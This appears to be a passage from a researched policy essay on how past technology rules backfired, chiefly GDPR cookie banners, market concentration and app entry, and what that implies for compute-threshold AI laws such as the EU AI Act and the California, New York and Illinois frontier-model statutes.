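# Unintended consequences of past technology regulations as a guide for AI rules

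## How technology rules backfire, and what AI rules now require

Technology regulation uses law to limit harms that the makers and buyers of a technology have too little reason to prevent on their own, such as a polluted river or a leaked medical record. Such rules change what people and firms find worthwhile, and they respond in some ways the legislature didn't intend. Some of these unintended consequences do little harm, and a few are welcome. Critics say a rule has backfired when the responses leave the original problem no better or create a similarly serious one elsewhere.

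Many of the best-documented cases of technology rules backfiring come from laws on data protection, chemicals and cryptocurrency. These cases are relevant to artificial intelligence because legislators have begun to use similar tools. The European Union, China and California already impose duties on the companies that build powerful AI models, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 1, 2027. Outside China, these duties mostly begin once a developer has used more than a set amount of computation to train a model, and several of the laws also require the developer to register with an authority. The older failures had more than one cause, and whether the AI rules will repeat them depends on what those causes were.

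### Five kinds of failure

Compliance theater means meeting a rule's formal demands without achieving its purpose. It arises because an official can check in an afternoon whether a document exists, but may need years to find out whether the danger it describes has shrunk. So laws often demand the document. For example, if a law requires a risk assessment for each of a company's 200 products, the company might buy a template and have a junior employee fill it in 200 times. The inspector would count 200 assessments and close the file, and the company would have complied without lying or changing any product.

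Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024), in *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, saw similar conditions in the EU's draft AI Act. The draft relied on firms to assess their own risks, as parts of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, had. Wolff, Lehr and Yoo expected the Act to be hard to enforce, both because of this reliance and because checks would be technically difficult.

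Incumbent entrenchment occurs when a rule strengthens established firms because its costs weigh more heavily on small or new ones. If compliance costs a flat $1 million a year, a firm earning $5 million spends 20% of its revenue on it, while a firm earning $5 billion spends 0.02%. Real compliance costs are rarely flat, since larger firms have more products and more lawyers to pay, but entrenchment requires only that costs grow more slowly than revenue. If the large firm paid fifty times as much, it would still spend only 1% of its revenue. A large company may therefore welcome a rule that it would not have proposed. In *Regulation for Systemic Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Liza warns that small and medium-sized firms may struggle with complex AI rules, which would leave large ones more powerful.

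Regulatory arbitrage means arranging a product, a firm or its legal home so that a weaker rule or a more lenient regulator applies. If a safety law covers firms with 50 or more employees, a firm of 60 can avoid it by splitting into two companies of 30 that still share an office. A firm can also move its registered seat to the country whose regulator has the smallest staff and leave its engineers where they are. Either move is worthwhile if it saves more than the lawyers' fees, and the receiving country may encourage relocation to gain taxes and jobs.

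Displacement occurs when a regulated activity moves to another jurisdiction instead of stopping or becoming safer. Suppose a new limit closes four of a country's smelters, each of which emitted 10 tons of a pollutant a year. Buyers still want as much metal as before, so four smelters open across the border, where the power is dirtier and each one emits 12 tons. Annual emissions fall by 40 tons at home and rise by 48 abroad, but the rule looks like a success in the country's own statistics. Production moved because the rule restricted supply in one place without reducing demand.

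Regrettable substitution is the replacement of a restricted thing with an unrestricted one that carries similar risks. If a ministry bans a solvent that damages the liver, for example, manufacturers look for a replacement that needs the least retooling. This is usually the solvent's nearest chemical relative, which the ban does not name. The properties that make it a good replacement may also make it toxic, and few people have tested it because few used it before.

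One rule can cause several of these failures at once, and fixing one may worsen another. Exempting small firms, for example, reduces entrenchment but also gives the firm of 60 a reason to split.

### How to tell whether a rule backfired

Whether a rule backfired depends on what would have happened in the same place and years without it, which nobody observed. Liza compares growth before and after the end of India's Licence Raj, the system of permits that governed setting up and running a business from about 1950 to 1991. The economy grew by around 3.5% a year under the system and much faster after the reforms of 1991, and Liza takes this as a sign of what overly strict regulation can do. That may be right, but Liza notes that the same reforms also lowered tariffs and invited foreign investment, so the comparison can't show how much each change contributed to the faster growth.

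Economists often estimate a law's effect with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Country A passes a data law, and the number of new apps launched there each month falls from 1,000 to 700. In neighboring Country B, which has no such law, launches fall from 1,000 to 850 over the same period because investors everywhere have become cautious. Country B's fall suggests that Country A would have lost 150 launches a month even without the law, so the best estimate of the law's effect is the other 150, or half of Country A's total fall.

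That subtraction assumes that, without the law, launches in A would have changed as they did in B. Researchers check whether launches in the two countries rose and fell together for a long time before the law. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though past data can't prove it.

The comparison country must also be unaffected by the law. If the law only moves 100 launches a month from A to B, A loses 100 and B gains 100, so the subtraction gives an effect of 200 even though the total has not changed. If firms instead follow A's law everywhere because that is simpler, launches fall in B too, and the subtraction understates the effect.

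American AI laws are likely to suffer from this second error. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as elsewhere. If the firm is right, researchers will find almost no unregulated American developers to compare with regulated ones.

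A study's start and end dates can also skew its findings. The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. Some firms changed their behavior in the interval to prepare, so a study that treats those two years as the period before the rule will understate the change. Ending a study too early can be just as misleading. If small firms' sales dip in the first six months, the cause might be a single round of legal bills, and the dip will fade, or the firms might be starting a slow exit from the market. Six months of data is not enough to tell which. Other effects accumulate slowly. A rule that deters ten startups a year does little visible damage in its first year, but after a decade it has deterred a hundred. The harm from a substitute chemical may take longer to appear than most studies last.

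Deciding whether a law backfired takes judgment, even with a sound estimate of its effects. A privacy law that reduces tracking but also drives some advertising firms out of business has achieved its purpose while causing harm. Anyone who calls that a backfire has to argue that the harm outweighs the benefit.

### Why remembered failures mislead

Rules that work attract little attention, partly because often nobody can identify what they prevented, such as a scandal averted by a filing requirement. Failures attract more because they lead to lawsuits, angry companies and good stories. Suppose that 10 of every 100 rules backfire, and that commentators write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90. Someone who reads all of this commentary will see 17 rules, 8 of them failures, and will conclude that nearly half of all rules backfire, when only one in ten does.

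O'Sullivan and Thierer (2019) make the usual argument in *Tech Policy, Unintended Consequences & the Failure of Good Intentions*. They call it "one of the iron laws of technology policy" that fixing one problem often creates another, and they support this with a string of cases. When a customer requested Alexa voice assistant recordings under the GDPR, Amazon sent the recordings to the wrong person. Online dice-rolling services for tabletop games shut down for fear of European regulators. These incidents are telling, but the essay includes no technology rule that worked and no comparison group for any that failed. Amazon's mistake, for example, is hard to assess without knowing how many such files it sent to the right customer.

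O'Sullivan and Thierer argue that the closures they mention are only the ones that became public, and that nobody complains on behalf of a venture that a law stopped before it began. This is true, and it is consistent with the objection. Collecting famous cases probably exaggerates how often rules backfire, but the visible closures under any single rule may well understate the damage it did.

A collection of failures can show how a regulation goes wrong, including which incentive was at work, what the regulator could check, and where the activity could move. Someone can then look for the same conditions in a new law. This is a more modest use of history than quoting a failure rate, and the evidence can support it.

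### Training compute and the FLOP

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which are adjusted during training by doing an enormous amount of arithmetic on examples. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, not the number performed per second.

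A chip that performed 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, one of the figures in the laws. Ten thousand such chips, working together without interruption, would need about 116 days to reach 10^26 and under 12 days to reach 10^25, the European figure.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Legislators like it because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The estimate takes some work, though, and the figure is at best a rough guide to danger. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy and required companies to report to the federal government on models above it. President Trump revoked the order on January 20,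 2025, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed in 2026, uses the same threshold, as do the laws of California and New York.

### Registration and licensing

A registration scheme requires a developer to tell an authority about itself or its model. A licensing scheme requires the developer to get the authority's approval before acting. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. The forms for the two schemes may look alike, but a registrar can only note that a form is late or false, and cannot refuse permission.

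New York's law shows that a registration rule can be worded much like a licensing rule. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. (A frontier developer is a company that trains models above the compute threshold, and a large one also has more than $500 million in annual revenue.) The statement covers the developer's names and addresses, its main owners and three contact people, and the Act gives the state office no power to approve or reject the model. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, which is less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold. The Act sets much larger penalties for other violations, such as failing to report a serious incident, at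 up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Registration had opened by mid-November 2026, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the deadline.

Registration and licensing tend to fail in different ways. Registration is cheap, so it seldom keeps anyone out of a market, but companies can file accurate forms without reducing the underlying risk, which leads to compliance theater. Licensing gives officials real power over the risk, but it makes every applicant wait, which hurts a new company more than an established one that already has a product to sell. Officials also have reason to be slow, because the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but will rarely hear of a useful product they rejected. The greater danger with licensing is therefore entrenchment, along with displacement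 if a neighboring country requires less.

### The rules as of December 2026

The table lists the main AI rules that use a compute threshold or require filings. The New York law and the first Illinois duties take effect in January 2027, and the other rules already apply.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models with "systemic risk") | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption that the developer can contest | Notify the European Commission; evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027 for models already on the market by then |
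| California, SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report safety incidents; large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | January 1, 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue lines as California | As in California; large developers must also file a disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 |
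| Illinois, SB 315 | Same compute and revenue lines as California | As in New York; large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year | January 1, 2027 for the filing; January 1, 2028 for the framework and audit |
| China, filing rules for algorithms and generative AI | A public-facing service able to shape public opinion or mobilize people; no compute threshold | Carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration | March 1, 2022 for recommendation algorithms; August 15, 2023 for generative AI |

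Compute plays a smaller part in the European law than the table might suggest. Most of the Act concerns uses of AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts these into four levels of risk, from practices that the Act bans to systems that pose little or no risk. The 10^25 compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models. China's rules depend on how a service might affect public opinion. The official term is "filing", but the authorities test generative models before launch, which makes the scheme close to licensing.

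The three American laws are nearly identical. Governor Newsom signed the first, California's, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect three months later, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In all three states, the count of operations includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The California Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions in California's law. It must consider how early a developer can know that the law covers it and whether outsiders could verify this.

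Some features of these laws look like responses to the older failures, most clearly the revenue threshold. A startup that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP on borrowed money still has to publish a short report and disclose accidents, but it doesn't have to write a safety framework or pay for an audit until its revenue passes $500 million. That should limit the entrenchment of large incumbents. It also means that a developer with little revenue can have lighter duties even if its model is dangerous, since revenue doesn't determine what a model can do.

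Illinois has gone furthest against compliance theater. Its law, which Governor Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, is the first in the country to require outside audits of these developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, bars fees that depend on the result, and gives the auditor access to unredacted documents. But much of the audit checks whether the developer has followed its own framework, so a developer can make that part easier to pass by promising little.

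There is still a case for starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right first step for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A detailed rule written in 2023 would probably require the wrong tests today. But a published plan shows only what a company intends to do, and someone still has to check whether the company followed it.

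Lawyers disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws substantially harmonized. Both are partly right. The thresholds are identical, but the duties differ: New York requires developers to renew their disclosure statements every two years, Illinois requires renewal every year, and only Illinois requires the audit. The thresholds probably matter more for regulatory arbitrage. A developer gains little by moving its headquarters from one of these states to another, or to Texas, because New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever its developer is based.

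## Cookie banners under European privacy law

Cookie banners are probably the most familiar example of compliance theater. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep items in a shopping cart as the visitor moves between pages. Others let an advertising company whose code runs on thousands of sites recognize the same browser on each one and build a record of what its owner reads and buys. European law gives people the right to refuse this tracking, and the banner is supposed to let them exercise it.

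### From legal consent to the banner

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002, as amended in 2009, forbids websites to store or read information on a visitor's device without consent, unless the information is strictly necessary for a service the visitor requested. This exception covers login and shopping-cart cookies but not advertising cookies. The directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, which has been the GDPR since May 2018.

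Under that definition, consent must be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) explains what this means for a website. The site may not set tracking cookies until the visitor has agreed, and neither scrolling down the page nor leaving a pre-ticked box ticked counts as agreement. The visitor must be able to agree to one purpose and not another, the site must name the companies that will process the data, and refusing must be as easy as accepting. If asked, the site must prove that it obtained consent.

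A site without tracking cookies needs no banner. But a site that sells targeted advertising may work with hundreds of companies, and each of them needs to know what the visitor chose. Consent-management platforms (CMPs) sell software that checks the browser for an earlier answer. If there is none, the software displays a notice, records the click and passes the answer to the site's advertising systems. Many CMPs use a common format from IAB Europe, an advertising trade body, that stores the answer as a short code participating companies have promised to obey. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) found CMPs on 11.6% of the European sites they sampled in 2018 and on 40.3% in 2024.

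### Why steering pays

A news site with a million visitors a month might earn 1 cent from each visitor who accepts tracking and half a cent from each who refuses, because advertisers pay more to reach people they can recognize. If the "Accept" and "Reject" buttons are equally prominent and half the visitors accept, the site earns €7,500 a month. If the owner then moves "Reject" behind a link marked "Settings" and acceptance rises to 72%, the site earns €8,600 a month. The change takes an afternoon and brings in an extra €13,200 a year.

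The owner could earn more by removing the banner and tracking everybody, but officials would easily notice that. A banner that steers visitors toward accepting looks compliant at a glance. To show that it isn't, someone has to click through its layers, check which cookies appear and when, and perhaps argue about the design in court. If the regulator fines one in a thousand such sites each year, and each fine is €500,000, the owner's expected loss is only €500 a year. Steering visitors remains profitable until the annual chance of a fine rises above about one in 38.

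The consent management platform (CMP) has little reason to object, because the site is its customer. Nouwens and colleagues found that the setup tools of popular CMPs still let a site count browsing alone as consent, even after the site had set the software to check for European visitors.

### What researchers found behind the banners

*We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2018) found that cookie notices became more common after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, but the overall amount of tracking stayed the same. The study followed the 500 most popular sites in each of the 28 countries then in the EU, 6,579 sites in all. The share with a cookie notice rose from 46.1% in January to 62.1% after the law began to apply. Only 37 sites asked for explicit consent before switching on their trackers, though another 147 stopped using tracking libraries.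 A few sites put cookies in questionable categories. A large American television network, for example, had labeled Google's advertising cookies as necessary for its website to work, which would exempt them from the consent requirement.

Small design choices had very large effects on consent. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling et al., 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site. Some notices listed categories of cookies with a tick box beside each. When the boxes were already ticked, 83.55% of the visitors who made a decision accepted everything, compared with 0.16% when the boxes were empty. Many visitors ignored the notice, so only about 30% of all mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors who saw the ticked version accepted everything. Records from Cookiebot, a consent management platform, covering about 2,000 other sites showed a similar gap, with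 98.84% accepting when boxes were ticked and 5.59% when they were empty.

The 0.16% figure may understate how many people would accept tracking, because empty boxes are also a default and accepting everything then took several extra clicks. When Utz and colleagues offered a plain choice between "Accept" and "Decline", more people accepted than declined. Some of those who accepted may not have minded tracking, and others may have wanted the notice to go away. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 respondents who had clicked on a notice gave annoyance as a reason.

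In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues collected the cookie banners of 680 popular British sites that used one of five leading consent management platforms, leaving out sites that built their own banners. They judged a banner to meet the law's most basic standards if it required a clear action, made refusing as easy as accepting and had no pre-ticked boxes. Only 11.8% did. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56.2% had pre-ticked options. The sites that listed their advertising partners named a median of 315, and reading a typical site's descriptions of them would take about half an hour. The true compliance rate among these sites was probably lower than 11.8%, since the test ignored colors, wording and what the cookies did afterward.

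The same researchers tested banners in the browsers of 40 people. Removing "Reject all" from the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. The participants were mostly students living in the United States, so the exact figure may not hold for European visitors, but the effect was in the same direction as in the German results.

A visitor who finds the reject button still depends on the software to pass that choice on. Matte, Bielova and Santos (2020) compared visitors' choices with the consent signals that banners sent to advertisers. According to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues, 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor made a choice, and 54% of the 560 sites examined more closely had at least one violation. In 7.7% of cases, the software ignored the visitor's choice, which an official looking only at the screen would have missed.

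Refusing cookies now leads to much less tracking than accepting them, but it doesn't stop tracking. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) reports that sites with a notice sent trackers an average of 43.4 requests before a visitor made a choice, 218.5 after a visitor accepted, and 44.5 after a visitor refused. Of the 602 sites where an automated visitor managed to refuse, 62% sent more tracker requests after the refusal than before it. Refusing on one site also doesn't undo an earlier acceptance on another. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, a 2025 paper on tracking cookies, describes how, after a visitor accepts a tracker's cookie on one site, the browser can send it back to the tracker from a second site whose banner offers a way to refuse.

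### Did the rule fail, or its enforcement?

Defenders of the law can reply that most of these banners were illegal. The GDPR's text rules out pre-ticked boxes, so sites that used them broke the rule and provide little evidence of what it would achieve if enforced. Nouwens and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their finding that only 11.8% of the banners they studied met minimal legal requirements, and called on data protection authorities to act.

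France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published new cookie guidelines in October 2020, gave sites six months to adapt and then began inspecting them. According to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), 125 online checks led to 94 orders to comply. The CNIL also imposed eight cookie fines between 2020 and 2022, totaling €421 million, of which Google paid €250 million and Facebook €60 million. Smaller companies often complied after an order alone. In July 2021 the CNIL told about 40 operators of busy sites to make refusing as easy as accepting, and its *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* reports that 30 did so.

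The clearest effect came after the CNIL fined Google and Facebook's owner, Meta, on December 31, 2021, for leaving a reject button off the first layer of their banners. Dimova and colleagues used web archives to reconstruct how sites looked at intervals from 2018 to 2024. They counted 16% more French sites with a reject option in March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL's earlier advice or the end of the grace period, which suggests that French sites responded more to large fines than to guidance. However, the French sample is small, with only 81 sites that had a detectable banner throughout.

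Other countries are a poor comparison group because the fines affected them too. Google redesigned its banner across the EU, and site owners elsewhere could read about the fines. Across all 30 countries in the study, the share of banners with a reject option rose from 2.94% in 2018 to 30.66% in 2024. Dimova and colleagues also found that countries with more cookie cases tended to have more reject buttons, but that the link with published guidance was stronger. This second finding is hard to reconcile with the French pattern. Spain had the most cases, 74, but only average compliance over the period. Slovakia had no recorded cases or guidance and still reached 43% by 2024.

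Some evidence suggests that enforcement reduced tracking as well as improving buttons. The CNIL monitored the 1,000 most popular sites in France and found that the share placing more than six third-party cookies before visitors made any choice fell from 24% in January 2021 to 12% in August 2022. The law forbids placing advertising cookies at that stage, so the fall is progress. It doesn't show how much tracking people experienced after they clicked "Accept", as 59% of French respondents said they did in June 2022. *The Internet with Privacy Policies* (2021) warns that, in GDPR studies generally, software that never clicks "Accept" will stop detecting trackers even if most visitors still get them. The CNIL was also judging its own campaign, and one of Dimova's co-authors works there.

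The defenders are largely right that enforcement was the problem with reject buttons, which appeared when a regulator insisted on them. But the rule also lets each site design its own banner, even though advertisers pay the site more when visitors consent, so regulators have to police banners site by site. They haven't always agreed on what to require, either. The CNIL insisted that sites make refusing as prominent as accepting on the banner's first layer, while Italy's authority discouraged this. Regulators also have to keep enforcing the rule. In September 2025 the CNIL fined a subsidiary of the clothing retailer Shein €150 million for placing cookies without consent, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices* page.

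### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a different approach on November 19, 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data laws. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) describes the Omnibus's two main articles on cookies. Article 88a would have moved the consent rules from the ePrivacy Directive into the GDPR. Article 88b would have required websites to obey a browser signal, so people could refuse tracking once instead of on every site.

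With a binding signal, the websites that profit from consent would no longer be the ones asking for it. Voluntary signals have failed before. All the major browsers supported Do Not Track, but Degeling and colleagues noted that many websites ignored it. Dimova and colleagues favor Article 88b because it would give users more control and make banners less varied. The article would also give more influence to browser makers, including Google, which sells advertising.

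Article 88a might have weakened the CNIL, the regulator with the best record of making cookie banners comply. At present any national authority can enforce the ePrivacy Directive, which is how the CNIL could fine companies based elsewhere in Europe. The GDPR leaves most supervision of a company to the country where it is based, and MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission's plan would concentrate cookie enforcement at the Irish authority.

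The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, deleted both articles in its negotiating position of October 21, 2026. Dachwitz (2026) reported in June, in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, that the Council wanted to drop the browser signal after intensive lobbying. The Council's text instead lists six purposes that need no consent, including measuring a site's audience and measuring ads matched only to the page. A site would also have to wait four months after a refusal before asking again. These changes could remove some banners and reduce repeat requests, but sites would still design the banners that remain.

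None of this is law yet. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament adopts its position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects that to happen in February 2027. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, and 19 digital rights groups have asked legislators to keep the Commission's plan for fewer banners, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

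### A record of clicks

The GDPR requires sites to prove that they have consent, so consent management platforms (CMPs) record what visitors click. Quantcast, one of the largest CMPs, once reported that more than 90% of a billion users had consented. But Utz and colleagues showed that the same notice can produce almost total acceptance or almost none, depending on whether its boxes are ticked by default, so a recorded click doesn't establish that the visitor wanted to be tracked.

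Regulators could see a site's banner and ask for its consent log. But the law was meant to give people control over tracking, and testing whether it did would have meant asking a sample of visitors what they wanted, making those choices on real sites, and counting the trackers that loaded anyway. Researchers later did parts of this, and the CNIL's cookie counts came close. No site had to report how many unwanted trackers it loaded, so site owners had little reason to reduce the number. AI developers will be in much the same position if the law checks only that they have filed a safety document.

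## European data protection law and the largest technology firms

Some economists predicted that privacy rules could favor large established firms over small and new ones, even firms like Google and Facebook that built their businesses on personal data. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic research by Martin and von Grafenstein, traces this idea to a 2015 paper by Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker. Economists have since looked for the effect in websites, apps, cloud computing and investment. They have good evidence that the GDPR increased Google's market share at first, but much less evidence that the effect lasted.

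### Three advantages of size

Large firms have an advantage because they can spread the cost of compliance over more customers. The GDPR requires a firm to know what personal data it holds and why, to answer people who ask to see or delete their data, and to document all of this. Much of the work costs nearly as much for 10,000 customers as for 10 million. The law tries to help smaller companies through industry codes of conduct and certificates that are supposed to take their needs into account. But Martin and von Grafenstein say that data protection authorities have made the procedures so complex that hardly anyone uses them.

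Large firms may also find it easier to get consent, because people already know them. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study by Godinho de Matos and Adjerid of a well-known telecom company that asked its customers for new consent under the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with third parties. These refusals hurt startups with no customers of their own most, because they often depend on data from third parties. The study covered only one company and didn't test how people would respond to the same request from an unknown firm.

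The third advantage comes from business customers. A website relies on outside vendors to sell its advertising, count its visitors and host its videos. Most vendors receive some data about visitors, which adds to the site's legal risk. Suppose a newspaper uses 15 vendors and its lawyer wants to cut the list to 12. The newspaper will probably keep Google, which brings in the most advertising and has a large legal department, and drop three small firms whose contracts it doesn't have time to check. Google's market share then rises even though the newspaper is sharing less data.

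### How websites chose their vendors

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the vendors on 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018. Their software loaded each home page as a visitor in France would see it and listed as vendors the outside companies that the page contacted. The first scan took place in the two days before the GDPR began to apply on May 25. A week after that date, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.5 to 12.4, or about 15%.

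Johnson and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. They counted each link between a site and a vendor as one sale. Four firms with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the smallest firm closes and the largest takes its customers, the index rises to 3,800. A monopoly has an index of 10,000.

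The concentration index for all vendors rose about 17% in the first week, from 146 to 171. Both figures are low because the index covers advertising sellers, video hosts and all other vendors as one market. Among advertising vendors alone, it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. In audience measurement, where Google Analytics dominates, it rose from 4,116 to 4,355. American merger guidelines at the time classified markets above 2,500 as highly concentrated.

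Google accounted for most of the change. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google's share of all links between sites and vendors rose from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, the index would have fallen by 6%. Google also lost customers, with the share of sites using Google Analytics dropping from 78.3% to 72.0%, but its competitors lost proportionally more.

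Legal caution probably explains part of the rise in concentration, which was 19.3% among vendors likely to handle personal data and only 5.6% among the rest. But sites may also have kept Google because it earned them more money, and the scans can't separate the two motives. Consent seems to have mattered little. The concentration index rose by 25 points both on sites with a consent or cookie-notice tool and on sites without one. Few banners in 2018 listed a site's vendors, so visitors could rarely favor vendors they knew.

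The way fines are calculated may have had the side effect of putting the most pressure on sites that handled relatively little European data. A fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. That equals 80% of a year's European revenue for a site that earns 5% of its revenue in Europe, but only 5% for a site that earns 80% there. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a mostly European audience, and they suggest that the fines were the reason.

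Most of these changes didn't last. By December 2018, the average site had as many vendors as before the GDPR, and overall concentration had returned to its earlier level. The main exception was advertising, where sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors than in May and concentration was 6.3% higher. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science* in 2023, reports the same pattern.

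The recovery is hard to interpret. Vendor use had grown by about 6% in the year before the GDPR, so without the law the average site might have had about 15 vendors by December, slightly more than it actually did. Weak enforcement may also have contributed. European regulators fined nobody in this industry for cookie violations until December 2020, so sites may have dropped vendors in May for fear of fines and restored them when none came. That would fit the lasting change in advertising, the area regulators criticized most.

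Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected websites for comparison, because sites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. They therefore put most weight on the first week. Three quarters of the fall in vendors came within days of the deadline. They cite Peukert and colleagues, who observed websites as an American visitor would and also found higher concentration, with Google dominant.

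### The missing apps

One of the most widely cited claims about the GDPR is that it eliminated a third of the apps in Google's Play Store. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) is the source of this claim and uses quarterly data on 4.1 million apps from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of available apps fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between the end of 2017 and the end of 2018. The number of new apps entering the store fell by 47.2% after the GDPR took effect.

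Janßen and colleagues attribute both changes to the law. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions, such as access to location or contacts, were almost twice as likely as other apps to disappear within a quarter. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, reply that the disappearance of apps from Google's store probably had more to do with Google than with the GDPR. In December 2017 Google announced minimum technical standards for apps, and it then removed many that developers had stopped updating. This was the largest cleanup in the store's ten years. They point out that the number of apps fell by 116,654 on a single day in March 2018, eight weeks before the GDPR applied, and by another half million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had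 always removed outdated apps, lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR applied, and it had been shrinking at a similar pace before.

Janßen and colleagues considered other changes in Google's policies and judged that they came too early or too late to explain the exits. But their comparison between countries fits a worldwide cleanup by Google at least as well as it fits the GDPR. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7% and 50% in six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, which is possible, since developers outside Europe must also comply if they have European users.

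The departed apps weren't very valuable, since they had only about 3.3% of total usage. In the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation*, Waldfogel, one of Janßen's co-authors, says the exits are "not a big deal because they don't have many users". He is more concerned about the apps that developers never launched.

The evidence on new apps is stronger, because the number entering Apple's store also fell by about half, and Google's cleanup can't explain that. Kollnig and Binns looked at the total number of apps in Apple's store, which can stay fairly steady for a while even if far fewer new ones arrive. But entry had begun to fall in both stores in the second half of 2017. Developers who saw the GDPR coming might have abandoned projects early, as Janßen and colleagues argue. The decline could also have come from a maturing market with fewer good ideas left to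 try.

The fall in new apps could matter a great deal to users. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as entry overall, so many of the missing apps would probably have been popular. If developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, a costly new law would mostly deter the failures. Janßen and colleagues used this finding to model consumer surplus, which is the value that people get from apps beyond what they pay for them. In their main estimate, the GDPR eventually reduces it by 32%, or by 17.5% if developers can partly predict success. These figures are projections, not observed losses. They describe a future market in which developers have launched every app under the GDPR, and they assume that the law caused the whole fall in entry.

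### Investment and data use

Young companies often depend on venture capital, money that investors provide in exchange for part ownership. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world. After the law took effect in May 2018, European ventures made fewer deals and raised less money relative to the others. The gap was widest for firms that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. The law's adoption in 2016 had a much smaller effect.

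Martin and von Grafenstein combine this study with two follow-ups, including *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* by Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025). They put the relative fall in monthly venture deals at about 22% to 25%, and the fall in average deal size at up to 33.8%. The main cause was that American investors invested less in Europe. Europe is vulnerable to a loss of American investment because it has little venture capital of its own. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* puts annual venture investment at an average of 0.2% of GDP in the EU and 0.7% in the United States.

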